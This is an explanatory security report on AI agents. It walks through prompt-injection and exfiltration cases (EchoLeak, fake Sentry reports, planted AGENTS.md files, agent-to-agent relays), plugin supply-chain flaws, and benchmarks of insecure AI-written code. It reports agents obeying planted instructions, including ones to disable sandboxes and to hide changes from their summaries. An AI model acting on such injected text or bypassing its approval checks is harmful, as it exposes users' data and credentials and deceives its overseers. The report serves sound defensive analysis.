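An agent can leak private data even if every tool checks its callers and every function does what its developer intended. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces this to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The attack needs all three, because the attacker must have data to steal, a way to instruct the model and a way to receive the data.

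A way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook, because any web request can carry data in its address. The owner of a website can log every address that visitors request from it. If a model writes a password into the address of an image on an attacker's site, the attacker gets the password when a browser loads the image. A link can carry the password in the same way, but somebody has to click it.

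Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data left rather than by making the model ignore injected text. But no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. Even a single server may be enough to allow the theft. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private code out.

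### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

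Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it also covers an agent that deletes records or pays the wrong person, even if no data leaves the company.

Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties, much like the one the Frontier Model Forum describes. Restricting any one of these properties prevents the theft of private messages but also limits what the assistant can do.

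| Property restricted | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | It can't summarise mail from anyone else |
| B | It works in a test environment without real data | It is no use for managing a real inbox |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has more to do |

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent needs all three because it reads strangers' emails, sees customers' orders and pays out money. A person could approve each refund. A payment service with fixed refund limits might also count as a reliable check, because the limits apply whatever the model writes.

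An agent can also change properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's systems. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session because any injected text is still in the context. A new session clears the context, but this helps only if the agent doesn't carry notes over in its memory.

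Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. Users may approve an action without reading the warning, and some background tasks have nobody available to approve anything. The rule also does not prevent false information in an agent's answers, and it supplements least privilege without replacing it. Architectures such as CaMeL, which limits what injected text can do, allow finer distinctions than the rule does.

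It is also hard to tell which of the properties an agent has. Microsoft 365 Copilot appeared to have no way to send data out, and Sentry's error records did not look like text from strangers.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites. For each question it finds related passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so text from outsiders can also enter the model's context.

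In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of how it worked.

1. An attacker emails an employee. The message reads like instructions to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets it through.
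2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about leave. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. The attacker has made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many common workplace topics.
3. Following the email, the model picks the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image on the attacker's server.
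4. A filter removes outside links and images from Copilot's answers. But Markdown, the formatting language of those answers, has several ways to write a link, and the filter recognises only some of them. The image stays.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears. The page's Content Security Policy, an allowlist of sites that the browser may contact, does not include the attacker's server. It does include Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service fetches any address it receives. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams passes the request, with the secret in it, to the attacker.

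The email also included a request that its reader not mention it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia says no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

Each part of the system relied on an assumption about another part or about the text passing through it.

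| Component | Assumption behind it | Where the assumption failed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Attacks look like instructions to an AI | The email addressed a person | Treat the classifier as one layer among several |
| Retrieval | Anything in an employee's mailbox can stand beside internal files | Strangers write to the mailbox | Use outside email only when the user asks for it |
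| Model | Retrieved passages are material for the answer | One passage contained instructions | Mark outside text as carrying no authority, which helps but is not reliable |
| Output filter | Links come in the forms the filter recognises | The image used another form | Allow a small, fixed subset of formatting and drop the rest |
| Browser policy | Permitted sites don't pass requests on | A Teams service did | Permit only the exact sources needed, and restrict services that fetch other addresses |

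*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), proposes most of these repairs. It also proposes routing images through a server that accepts only addresses it has signed. The browser policy failed in much the same way as the allowlists in Flowise and Upsonic, because an allowlist offers little protection if something on it will carry out any caller's request.

Reddy and Gujral also chart which of eight defences would stop each step of the attack. They describe some entries as results "in our tests", but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the chart is best read as reasoning. In the chart, using only internal sources by default fails to stop the leak, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context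 can't influence the answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. The second change matters more because it separates outside text from private data instead of closing one route between them.

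EchoLeak involved ordinary coding flaws. The output filter missed some links, and the Teams service fetched addresses it should have refused. Repairing either flaw would have broken this version of the attack. But Aim Labs had found several versions, including one through SharePoint that required the victim to accept an invitation. All of them depended on Copilot's ability to read email, search private files and display formatted answers, and these features worked as intended. Displaying an answer gave Copilot property C of the Rule of Two, because browsers load images automatically. A designer applying the rule might have missed this because Copilot couldn't send messages.

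Willison's list shows that Reddy and Gujral exaggerate when they say such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak. EchoLeak was itself a researchers' demonstration with no known victims. Its main novelty was that the user did not have to click a link or direct the assistant to a malicious document.

### Sentry: an error log that anyone can write to

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. To receive reports from visitors' browsers, a website includes a Data Source Name (DSN) in its public code. The DSN lets anyone send error reports to the site's Sentry project but not read them.

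Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this to run code on a developer's computer.

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the website's code.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report. Its text includes a "Resolution" section, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry issues.
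4. The agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, and the false one enters the model's context.
5. The model writes a tool call to run the command. In Tenet's demonstration, the command downloaded and ran a harmless package that Tenet controlled.

A malicious package would run with the developer's permissions. It could read cloud keys, code repository credentials and other secrets on the machine.

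This is more purely a design flaw than EchoLeak. Sentry has to accept reports from strangers because a website's visitors are strangers. The MCP server returns the stored reports, and the agent runs commands because repairing software often requires it. The developer could easily miss property A because an error log appears to come from the company's own application. The refund agent's delivery notes pose the same problem.

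Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that they had a valid DSN that would accept injected reports. According to HEAL Security, 71 of them appear in a ranking of the top million websites. The count does not show how many had connected a coding agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands, so the number an attacker could have compromised this way may have been much lower.

The evidence from actual agents is stronger but harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations and had an 85% success rate. Hackread, however, reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test code, so that figure may count only the organisations where the attack succeeded, rather than all those tested. The reports also leave unclear whether the 85% refers to organisations, agents or individual reports. Either way, many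 agents in ordinary use ran a stranger's command, including one at a company valued at about $250 billion.

Tenet informed Sentry on June 3, 2026. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker can get past it by using different words.

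Sentry is right that it can't reliably separate false reports from real ones without giving up public DSNs. Labelling the text that outsiders control would not reliably fix the problem either. Tenet's agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Changes to the agent are therefore more dependable. A developer can require approval for each command, or run the agent in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can't download unknown packages.

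These measures also show that Tenet exaggerates when it says nothing catches the attack. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone has authorised the command. Tenet argues that firewalls and malware detectors miss the attack because every action in the chain is authorised, which may be true of tools that look for intruders. Tenet, which specialises in securing agents, concludes that only a check while the agent is running can stop the attack. It has released a free tool to make Cursor and Claude Code more resistant.

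### Instructions from another agent

The three properties can also be spread across several agents. One agent might read web pages and pass requests to a second, which doesn't read web pages itself but can run commands. Each agent looks acceptable on its own under the Rule of Two.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond in such an arrangement. In July 2025 they built three small applications with LangChain and LangGraph and gave the agents command-line access. They then tried to get 18 models to install malware by delivering the same kind of instruction in different ways.

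| Where the instruction came from | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| A document the agent retrieved for an innocent user | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Another agent, which had retrieved it from a document | 100% (18 of 18) |

Some models refused the instruction when it came from a user or a document but carried it out when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since the second agent receives the instruction as its assigned task, without the surrounding document that might have made it look suspicious.

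The percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. The researchers tried several wordings, and a model could be vulnerable to only some of them. They tested 18 models, so the gap between attacks through documents and attacks through other agents is only three models. The applications were artificial, and the results describe models available in mid-2025.

Whatever the exact figures, if an agent has read untrusted text, its messages to other agents are untrusted too. Developers should apply the Rule of Two to the whole group of agents, and the agent that runs commands should check a request from another agent as strictly as one from a stranger.

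### Whether better models will solve the problem

These restrictions might become unnecessary as developers keep training models to resist injected text. Some companies are already acting on growing confidence in their models. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, letting Claude Code take more actions without asking the user. He still warns against combining the three abilities.

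Tenet's results suggest that training had not solved the problem by June 2026. Its 85% figure is not a general rate for prompt injection, because Tenet designed the attack, chose the targets and sells a defence. A newer model might well refuse this false report, but an attacker can rewrite it. Adaptive attacks succeeded nearly every time in the 2025 experiments, which is a reason to distrust scores from a fixed set of tests.

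Even a low success rate can be too high, because an attacker can try many times. If an injected email works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 emails raise it to 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that refuses one email will probably refuse a near copy, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than these figures. Willison makes a similar point about filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

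Greater capability can also help the attacker. Ravia observes that the skill that made Copilot's model useful at work also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. Better training can offset this and is worth having in any agent. It may be enough by itself where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as in an agent that sorts public comments by topic. But an attacker may need to succeed only once against an agent that holds a company's files or a developer's keys, so removing one of the three abilities is still the safer choice for such an agent.

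## Coding agents: instruction files and plugins treated as trusted

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits a developer's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. It has all three of the abilities Willison describes, and would be much less useful without any one of them: it can access private code and keys, read text written by strangers, and use the internet to download packages. In the Sentry attack, the stranger's text arrived in a tool result. Such text can also arrive in files that the agent loads when it starts and whose instructions it is designed to follow.

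### What an agent loads before it starts

- **Instruction files.** These hold notes for the agent in plain text, such as how to run a project's tests. Codex reads files named `AGENTS.md` from three places, which *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) lists as the user's own Codex folder, the top folder of the project, and any folders between there and the one where the agent is working. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. Since September 2026 it has also read `AGENTS.md` if there is no `CLAUDE.md`, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*.
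- **Settings.** These determine, among other things, which model service the agent contacts and when it must ask for approval. Some apply to one project and others to the whole computer.
- **Tool servers.** The settings list the MCP servers the agent can use, with the command that starts each local one.
- **Plugins.** A plugin can bundle an MCP server with "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced an open standard for such bundles. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugin components run without a sandbox and inherit all of the user's permissions.

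Attackers already use project files of this kind. Google Cloud describes a settings file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that an editor reads when someone opens the folder. The file led to outside code being downloaded and run, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers.

### How a text file comes to act like a program

A settings file that contains a command is obviously dangerous. An instruction file contains only sentences, but it can have the same effect as a script if the model makes tool calls to carry them out. The main difference is that a script does the same thing every time, while a model may refuse to follow the instructions.

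Operating systems protect users from downloaded programs by asking for approval before running them. They don't do this for text files, because opening a text file used to be harmless.

Earlier in 2026, NVIDIA's security researchers showed that a malicious code library could plant such a file. According to a summary on daily.dev, the library overwrote a project's `AGENTS.md` during the build. The new text told Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs, ignore the user's actual request and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library. This is fair as a description of the attacker's access, since a malicious library can already run code, but the planted file also corrupts the summaries that a developer would rely on to notice the change.

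Agents may follow text in other files too. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack that used a README, the introductory document found in nearly every project. The README recommended a security script, and an agent that had been asked to test the project's security ran it. When Claude Code finds certain settings files in a folder, it asks whether the user trusts the folder, but a README doesn't trigger that question.

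Even text written without malice can lead an agent to install untrusted code. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who found documentation that named packages nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company ran one within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. The researchers traced installations to agents including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

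### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack found on a customer's computer. The company's monitoring product had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine, where the attack went as follows.

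1. A web page saves `AGENTS.md` to the Downloads folder.
2. The user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task.
3. Codex reads the file, which looks like routine engineering guidelines. A section near the end presents some changes as setting up tools for the task.
4. Codex adds an MCP server to its own machine-wide settings, as the file instructs. The command that supposedly starts the server installs the package instead.

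The security engineer Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file also included an instruction for Codex to open a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox turned off.

In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex refused a short request to install a package, so the file's length and dull tone contributed to the attack's success.

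The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. The file told the agent to send its model requests through a "company gateway" that was really the researchers' server. Those requests carry the user's login token, so whoever runs the server could take over the account. Markovic reports that Claude Code followed the instruction about half the time. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) instead reports that the attack went on to run code half the time, with the server answering in place of the model. Both could be right if the server nearly always got code to run once it controlled the replies. The figures for the two agents don't measure their relative safety, since the files and the goals were different.

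The 90% figure also applies only when the file is in place and someone opens Codex in the same folder. Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page could have put it there, but so could another program or an ordinary download. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking and show a notification, while Brave asks first.

At about half of the companies that are Forever Security's customers, somebody was running a coding agent in the Downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it or use a new download. This doesn't mean that half of all developers do it. The attack works only if a user starts an agent in a folder full of files from the internet, which both OpenAI and Anthropic advise against, although the report's executive summary says that nobody has to make a mistake.

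### Folder trust and settings that persist

Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. This rule suits a project folder, where a developer can review the instructions and expect them to stay the same, but trusting Downloads also means trusting files that arrive later. An agent could instead store the exact contents of each instruction file the user has accepted and ask again if they change. NVIDIA similarly recommends using security software to protect `AGENTS.md` and watch for unexpected changes.

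The planted file needs to work only once, because Codex's machine-wide settings apply to every later session. Codex will run the attacker's command whichever project the user opens, even after the user deletes `AGENTS.md`. Users who may have followed such a file should check their settings for unfamiliar tool servers and changed service addresses. They should also replace their login tokens, since a stolen token keeps working after the settings are fixed.

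*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly responded to the research by November 2. Forever Security says the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. Anomaly took a similar position on OpenCode's tool servers.

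This understates the vendors' responsibility. Browsers display phishing pages, but they also warn users about known ones. An agent can follow a project's instructions about testing and formatting without letting those instructions authorize changes to its own machine-wide settings. Claude Code normally asks a person before making a change like the one in the test, so at least one vendor already treats such changes as special. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic had also released three patches for attacks through settings files in the six months before July.

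### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Developers can read an instruction file before using it, but few will read all the code in a plugin every time it changes. Marketplaces, which are catalogues listing where an agent can fetch each plugin, let a reviewer pin a plugin to an approved version. The plugin's code is often kept in a repository managed with Git, which records successive versions of a project. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different hash. The reviewer records the approved commit's hash in the catalogue, and users should then receive exactly that code whatever the plugin's owner does later.

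In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this guarantee failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it.

Git also has branches, which are names that an owner can point at any commit. A branch can have almost any name, including one that looks like a hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git uses the branch when a name could mean either a branch or a commit. The owner of a repository could therefore name a branch after the approved commit's hash and put different code in it. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then selected it by a temporary label, and a branch could have the same name as that label.

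The fix adds one check after Git has delivered the files. The agent looks up the hash of the commit they came from and stops if it differs from the pinned hash. Before the fix, the agents used the pinned hash as a name to look up, but its security value comes from verifying the contents.

As of September 18, no vendor had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number. Later that month, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the discoverers' account with the vendors' pages.

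| Agent | Repaired version | Public evidence from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | The release notes don't mention it; AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check on the hashes of Git plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

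OpenAI's changelog entry is the best independent support for the finding because it describes the missing check. A company that uses CVE numbers or release notes to decide what to update would have had no reason to update Claude Code quickly.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and scanners, and some of its claims are too broad. It calls the attack "zero-click" because someone who already has the plugin doesn't have to do anything more, but the attacker must control the plugin's repository. The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who stole the maintainer's password, or a new owner. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the version of the attack that affects three of the four agents requires a plugin hosted elsewhere. The report's figure of "millions" of affected agents doesn't account for this.

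AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, although the same report describes AIR's earlier work on 925 skills hijacked through their repositories. The flaw matters because it affected the careful users who had relied on reviewed and pinned plugins.

Many plugins may have no pin. Red Hat wrote in August that plugin updates for Claude Code had no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever its owner had published most recently. Pins are optional in a catalogue, which probably explains why Red Hat's account seems to conflict with Plugin4Shell. The branch trick is unnecessary for a malicious owner whose plugin isn't pinned.

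### A tampered extension from a verified account

An incident on October 29 shows the risk of accepting updates automatically. For about 11 hours, the marketplace for extensions to the code editor Cursor, which Cursor runs, offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension. The copy came from Anthropic's verified account there, and Cursor installs extension updates automatically unless users change the setting. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, Cursor put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000.

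The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to enable remote login, which failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. But updating to a clean version didn't remove the attacker's key or the settings that made the code keep retrying.

By November 2, neither company had explained how the copy got there. An Anthropic employee said that someone had misused access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's own systems were not compromised. A user who had pinned an earlier, reviewed version would have been safe, but pinning also delays security fixes until somebody reviews the new version and updates the pin.

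### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also harm a user's files when nobody is attacking it. It normally runs with the user's own privileges, and a command that completes a task may delete or overwrite something the user never mentioned. The user's approval of the task doesn't prevent this if neither the user nor the model predicts it.

A 2026 study of agents and file systems gave an agent 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent worked in an experimental file system that stages its changes so the user can review them before they become permanent. It corrected its own mistakes in eight of the tasks, and in all 11 the user could still undo the damage. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as it did without the experimental system and interrupted the user less. The researchers chose the 11 tasks for their side effects, so the results show that agents can recover from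 such damage but not how often they cause it.

### Prompts, filters and isolation

Coding agents limit dangerous actions mainly by asking the user for approval, checking the text of a command, or having the operating system restrict what a command can access.

| Control | What it relies on | Where it works well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A person's judgement | Rare actions with clear consequences | The person approves out of habit or can't see what the command will do |
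| Command filter | Recognising a command from its text | Reducing the number of prompts for harmless commands | The same operation can be written in many ways |
| Operating-system isolation | Limits on files, network and programs | Containing commands whose effects nobody predicted | The limits are too loose, or something outside them trusts a file written inside |

Approval prompts are the most flexible control, since a person can consider things no rule covers. They also lose their effect most easily with repeated use. A developer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day will probably give the next one little attention. The prompt may also not show that the command came from a planted file rather than the developer's own request.

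Filters reduce the number of approval prompts by letting familiar commands through. A 2026 survey found text-matching command filters unsound in 10 of 11 open-source agents. These filters have the same weakness as Semantic Kernel's blocklist, because a command line is also a programming language. They still help against accidents, because a model usually writes a mistaken command in its ordinary form.

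Isolation doesn't depend on recognising the command or knowing who suggested it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as combining a sandbox, which determines what the model's commands can technically do, with an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission, for example before a command leaves the sandbox or uses the network. This seems the best division of work, because ordinary edits and tests can run without interruption and users are prompted only about actions that deserve attention.

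NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that some coding agents don't turn their sandbox on by default and that sandboxes differ between operating systems. It adds that the way sandbox modes interact with permissions makes it harder to tell what an agent is allowed to do.

In the Downloads attack, the planted file didn't need to break out of a sandbox if it could get Codex to change the settings that control the next session. The agent's settings, instruction files and plugins should therefore be read-only inside the sandbox, and any change should require separate approval. Isolation doesn't check the quality of permitted work, so an agent confined to the project folder can still write insecure code there.

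## Moltbook: security flaws in software written by AI

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It attracted wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI built it from his vision for the technical architecture. This practice, in which a person describes the software they want and a model writes it with little review, is called vibe coding. Within days, security researchers browsing the site like ordinary visitors discovered that anyone could read and change its whole database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

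### A public key with no rules behind it

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a service that hosts databases. On many websites, the browser contacts the company's own server program, which controls what is fetched from the database. Supabase also lets the browser query the database directly, so a small team doesn't have to write that program. The browser identifies the project with a key in the site's JavaScript code, where any visitor can find it, like the DSN that websites publish for Sentry.

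Publishing this key is safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules for each table that determine which rows a caller may read or change. A rule for private messages might return a row only to its sender and recipient, so a stranger who requested every message would get an empty list. Moltbook had no such rules. Business Today (2026) reported that anyone who found the key could therefore access everything.

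The missing row-level security rules probably had no visible effect on the site, because its pages requested only the data they needed to display. Someone testing whether Moltbook worked would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### What strangers could read and change

| Data | Amount | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access tokens | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
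| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Identify or contact people who expected privacy |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, along with the OpenAI keys that some contained |
| Public posts | All | Rewrite them |

The 1.5 million tokens belonged to the agents of only about 17,000 people, because one person could register any number of agents. The number of email addresses is less certain. Wiz counted more than 17,000 owners in one table and 29,631 addresses in another. Together these exceed the figure of 35,000, perhaps because some people appear in both tables. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000.

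The ability to rewrite posts was especially dangerous on a site whose readers are agents. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post and reached thousands of agents, including some with access to their owners' files or accounts.

Moltbook's team repaired the database in stages on the night of January 31.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:06 | Researchers report the missing rules |
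| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 00:13 | It secures messages, votes and other tables |
| 00:31 | Researchers find that they can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Researchers find more exposed tables, including one with 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the last of them |

Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but the four rounds of repair suggest that row-level security was missing from several tables. If the database had refused every request by default, as an allowlist does, pages would have loaded blank and revealed the omission. Wiz similarly suggests that coding assistants should turn on row-level security by default when they build on Supabase.

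The researchers deleted the data they had accessed, but the fix could not recover any data that others had copied. At least one other researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw.

### Was AI to blame?

The founder's statement suggests why nobody caught the mistake, since someone who has not written the code may not know which protections it needs. It does not prove that a person would have done better, because human programmers also forget access rules.

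In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (April 2026), Ong and Vikati asked two coding agents to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, and left the security choices open. They then ran 33 attack tests against the finished applications. The scores depended mostly on the application's web framework, which supports the case for safer defaults in services such as Supabase.

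Wiz reports finding keys and secrets in the browser code of other vibe-coded applications too, but such cases can't show how common the problem is. Estimating that requires giving many models the same tasks and checking all the code they write.

### Eighty tasks and four weaknesses

Since 2025, Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, has run the best-known test of this kind. The test gives a model a function with a gap in it and a comment describing the missing code, such as "get all columns from the 'users' table" for a given user. The instructions do not mention security. The model can fill the gap safely, in this example with a parameterised query, or unsafely, by pasting the user's input into the SQL. Veracode's static analyser then checks the code for the weakness the task was designed to test.

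There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) includes the original results from July 2025, when more than 100 models introduced a flaw in 45% of tasks. The next table compares the share of secure results for each weakness with the rates in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

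| Weakness | What goes wrong | Secure in 2025 | Secure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a database command | 80% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a broken or risky algorithm | 86% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page includes someone's text in a form that browsers run as code | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | Input can forge entries in a log | 12% | 12% |

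The 45% figure depends heavily on which four weaknesses Veracode tested. In 2025, the models would have failed about 17% of the tasks if Veracode had tested only SQL injection and cryptography, and about 87% if it had tested only the other two weaknesses.

The low scores for cross-site scripting and log injection are also hard to interpret. To prevent these weaknesses, a programmer has to know which data comes from outsiders and whether another part of the program has already cleaned it. Veracode acknowledges that a single function does not contain this information. A model does not need it to prevent SQL injection, because a parameterised query is safe whatever the input. But a model that fails a cross-site scripting or log injection task may have written code that would be safe in one application and dangerous in another.

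Veracode chose weaknesses that its own analyser detects accurately, so it did not have to review the results by hand. It left out flaws in file paths because a safe answer depends on which files the application should allow. This is reasonable for an automated test, but unchecked paths were among the most worrying bugs that Ananto and colleagues found in MCP servers. The test does not cover missing access rules like Moltbook's either. Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it works. However, a manual check of a small sample found very little code that was secure only because it did nothing useful.

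### A flat average with some exceptions

The average has barely changed. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported it as 55% secure, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported 56% in July. Six of the 11 models on the July leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. Models designed for coding did no better than general ones, and model size made almost no difference.

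Individual models have done better. GPT-5 Mini reached 72% in October 2025, when most other companies' models scored between 50% and 59%. GPT-5.5 led in July 2026 with 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

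Veracode attributes the plateau mainly to training data, since models learn from public code that contains many insecure examples. It gives the same explanation for Java, where only 29% of results were secure and much of the public code predates modern defences. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also can't be complete, because companies that presumably train on much the same public code have produced models with scores almost 20 points apart.

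### Tests that run the program

Other researchers run the generated program and then attack it. In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application, and researchers try to exploit it if it passes functional tests. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI-written code.

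*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, which tests coding agents on existing projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Its 186 tasks come from mistakes that human programmers made and later fixed.

1. The researchers find a change to an open-source project that repaired a security flaw and added tests for it.
2. They return to the version just before the repair and remove the flawed feature.
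3. An agent receives the project and a description of the feature, with no mention of the flaw.
4. The agent writes the feature, and the project's functional tests check whether it works.
5. The tests from the original repair check whether the agent has made the same mistake.

One task involves checking passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. If an account has no usable password, the safe version still does a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version skipped this check and returned immediately. Its result was correct, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist.

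The best agent in the original study, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks (about 106) and code that was both working and secure for 11.8% (about 22).

### How one result produces several percentages

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and publishes scores for new models. It excludes tasks whose security tests require details that hardly anyone would guess, and its percentages suggest that this leaves 179. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the highest score as of September 2026, from Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the underlying counts.

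- The agent wrote working code for 156 tasks, which is 87.2% of 179.
- Of those 156 solutions, 67 also passed the security tests. They make up 37.4% of all the tasks and 42.9% of the working solutions.
- The other 89 solutions worked but were insecure. They make up 49.7% of all the tasks and 57.1% of the working solutions.

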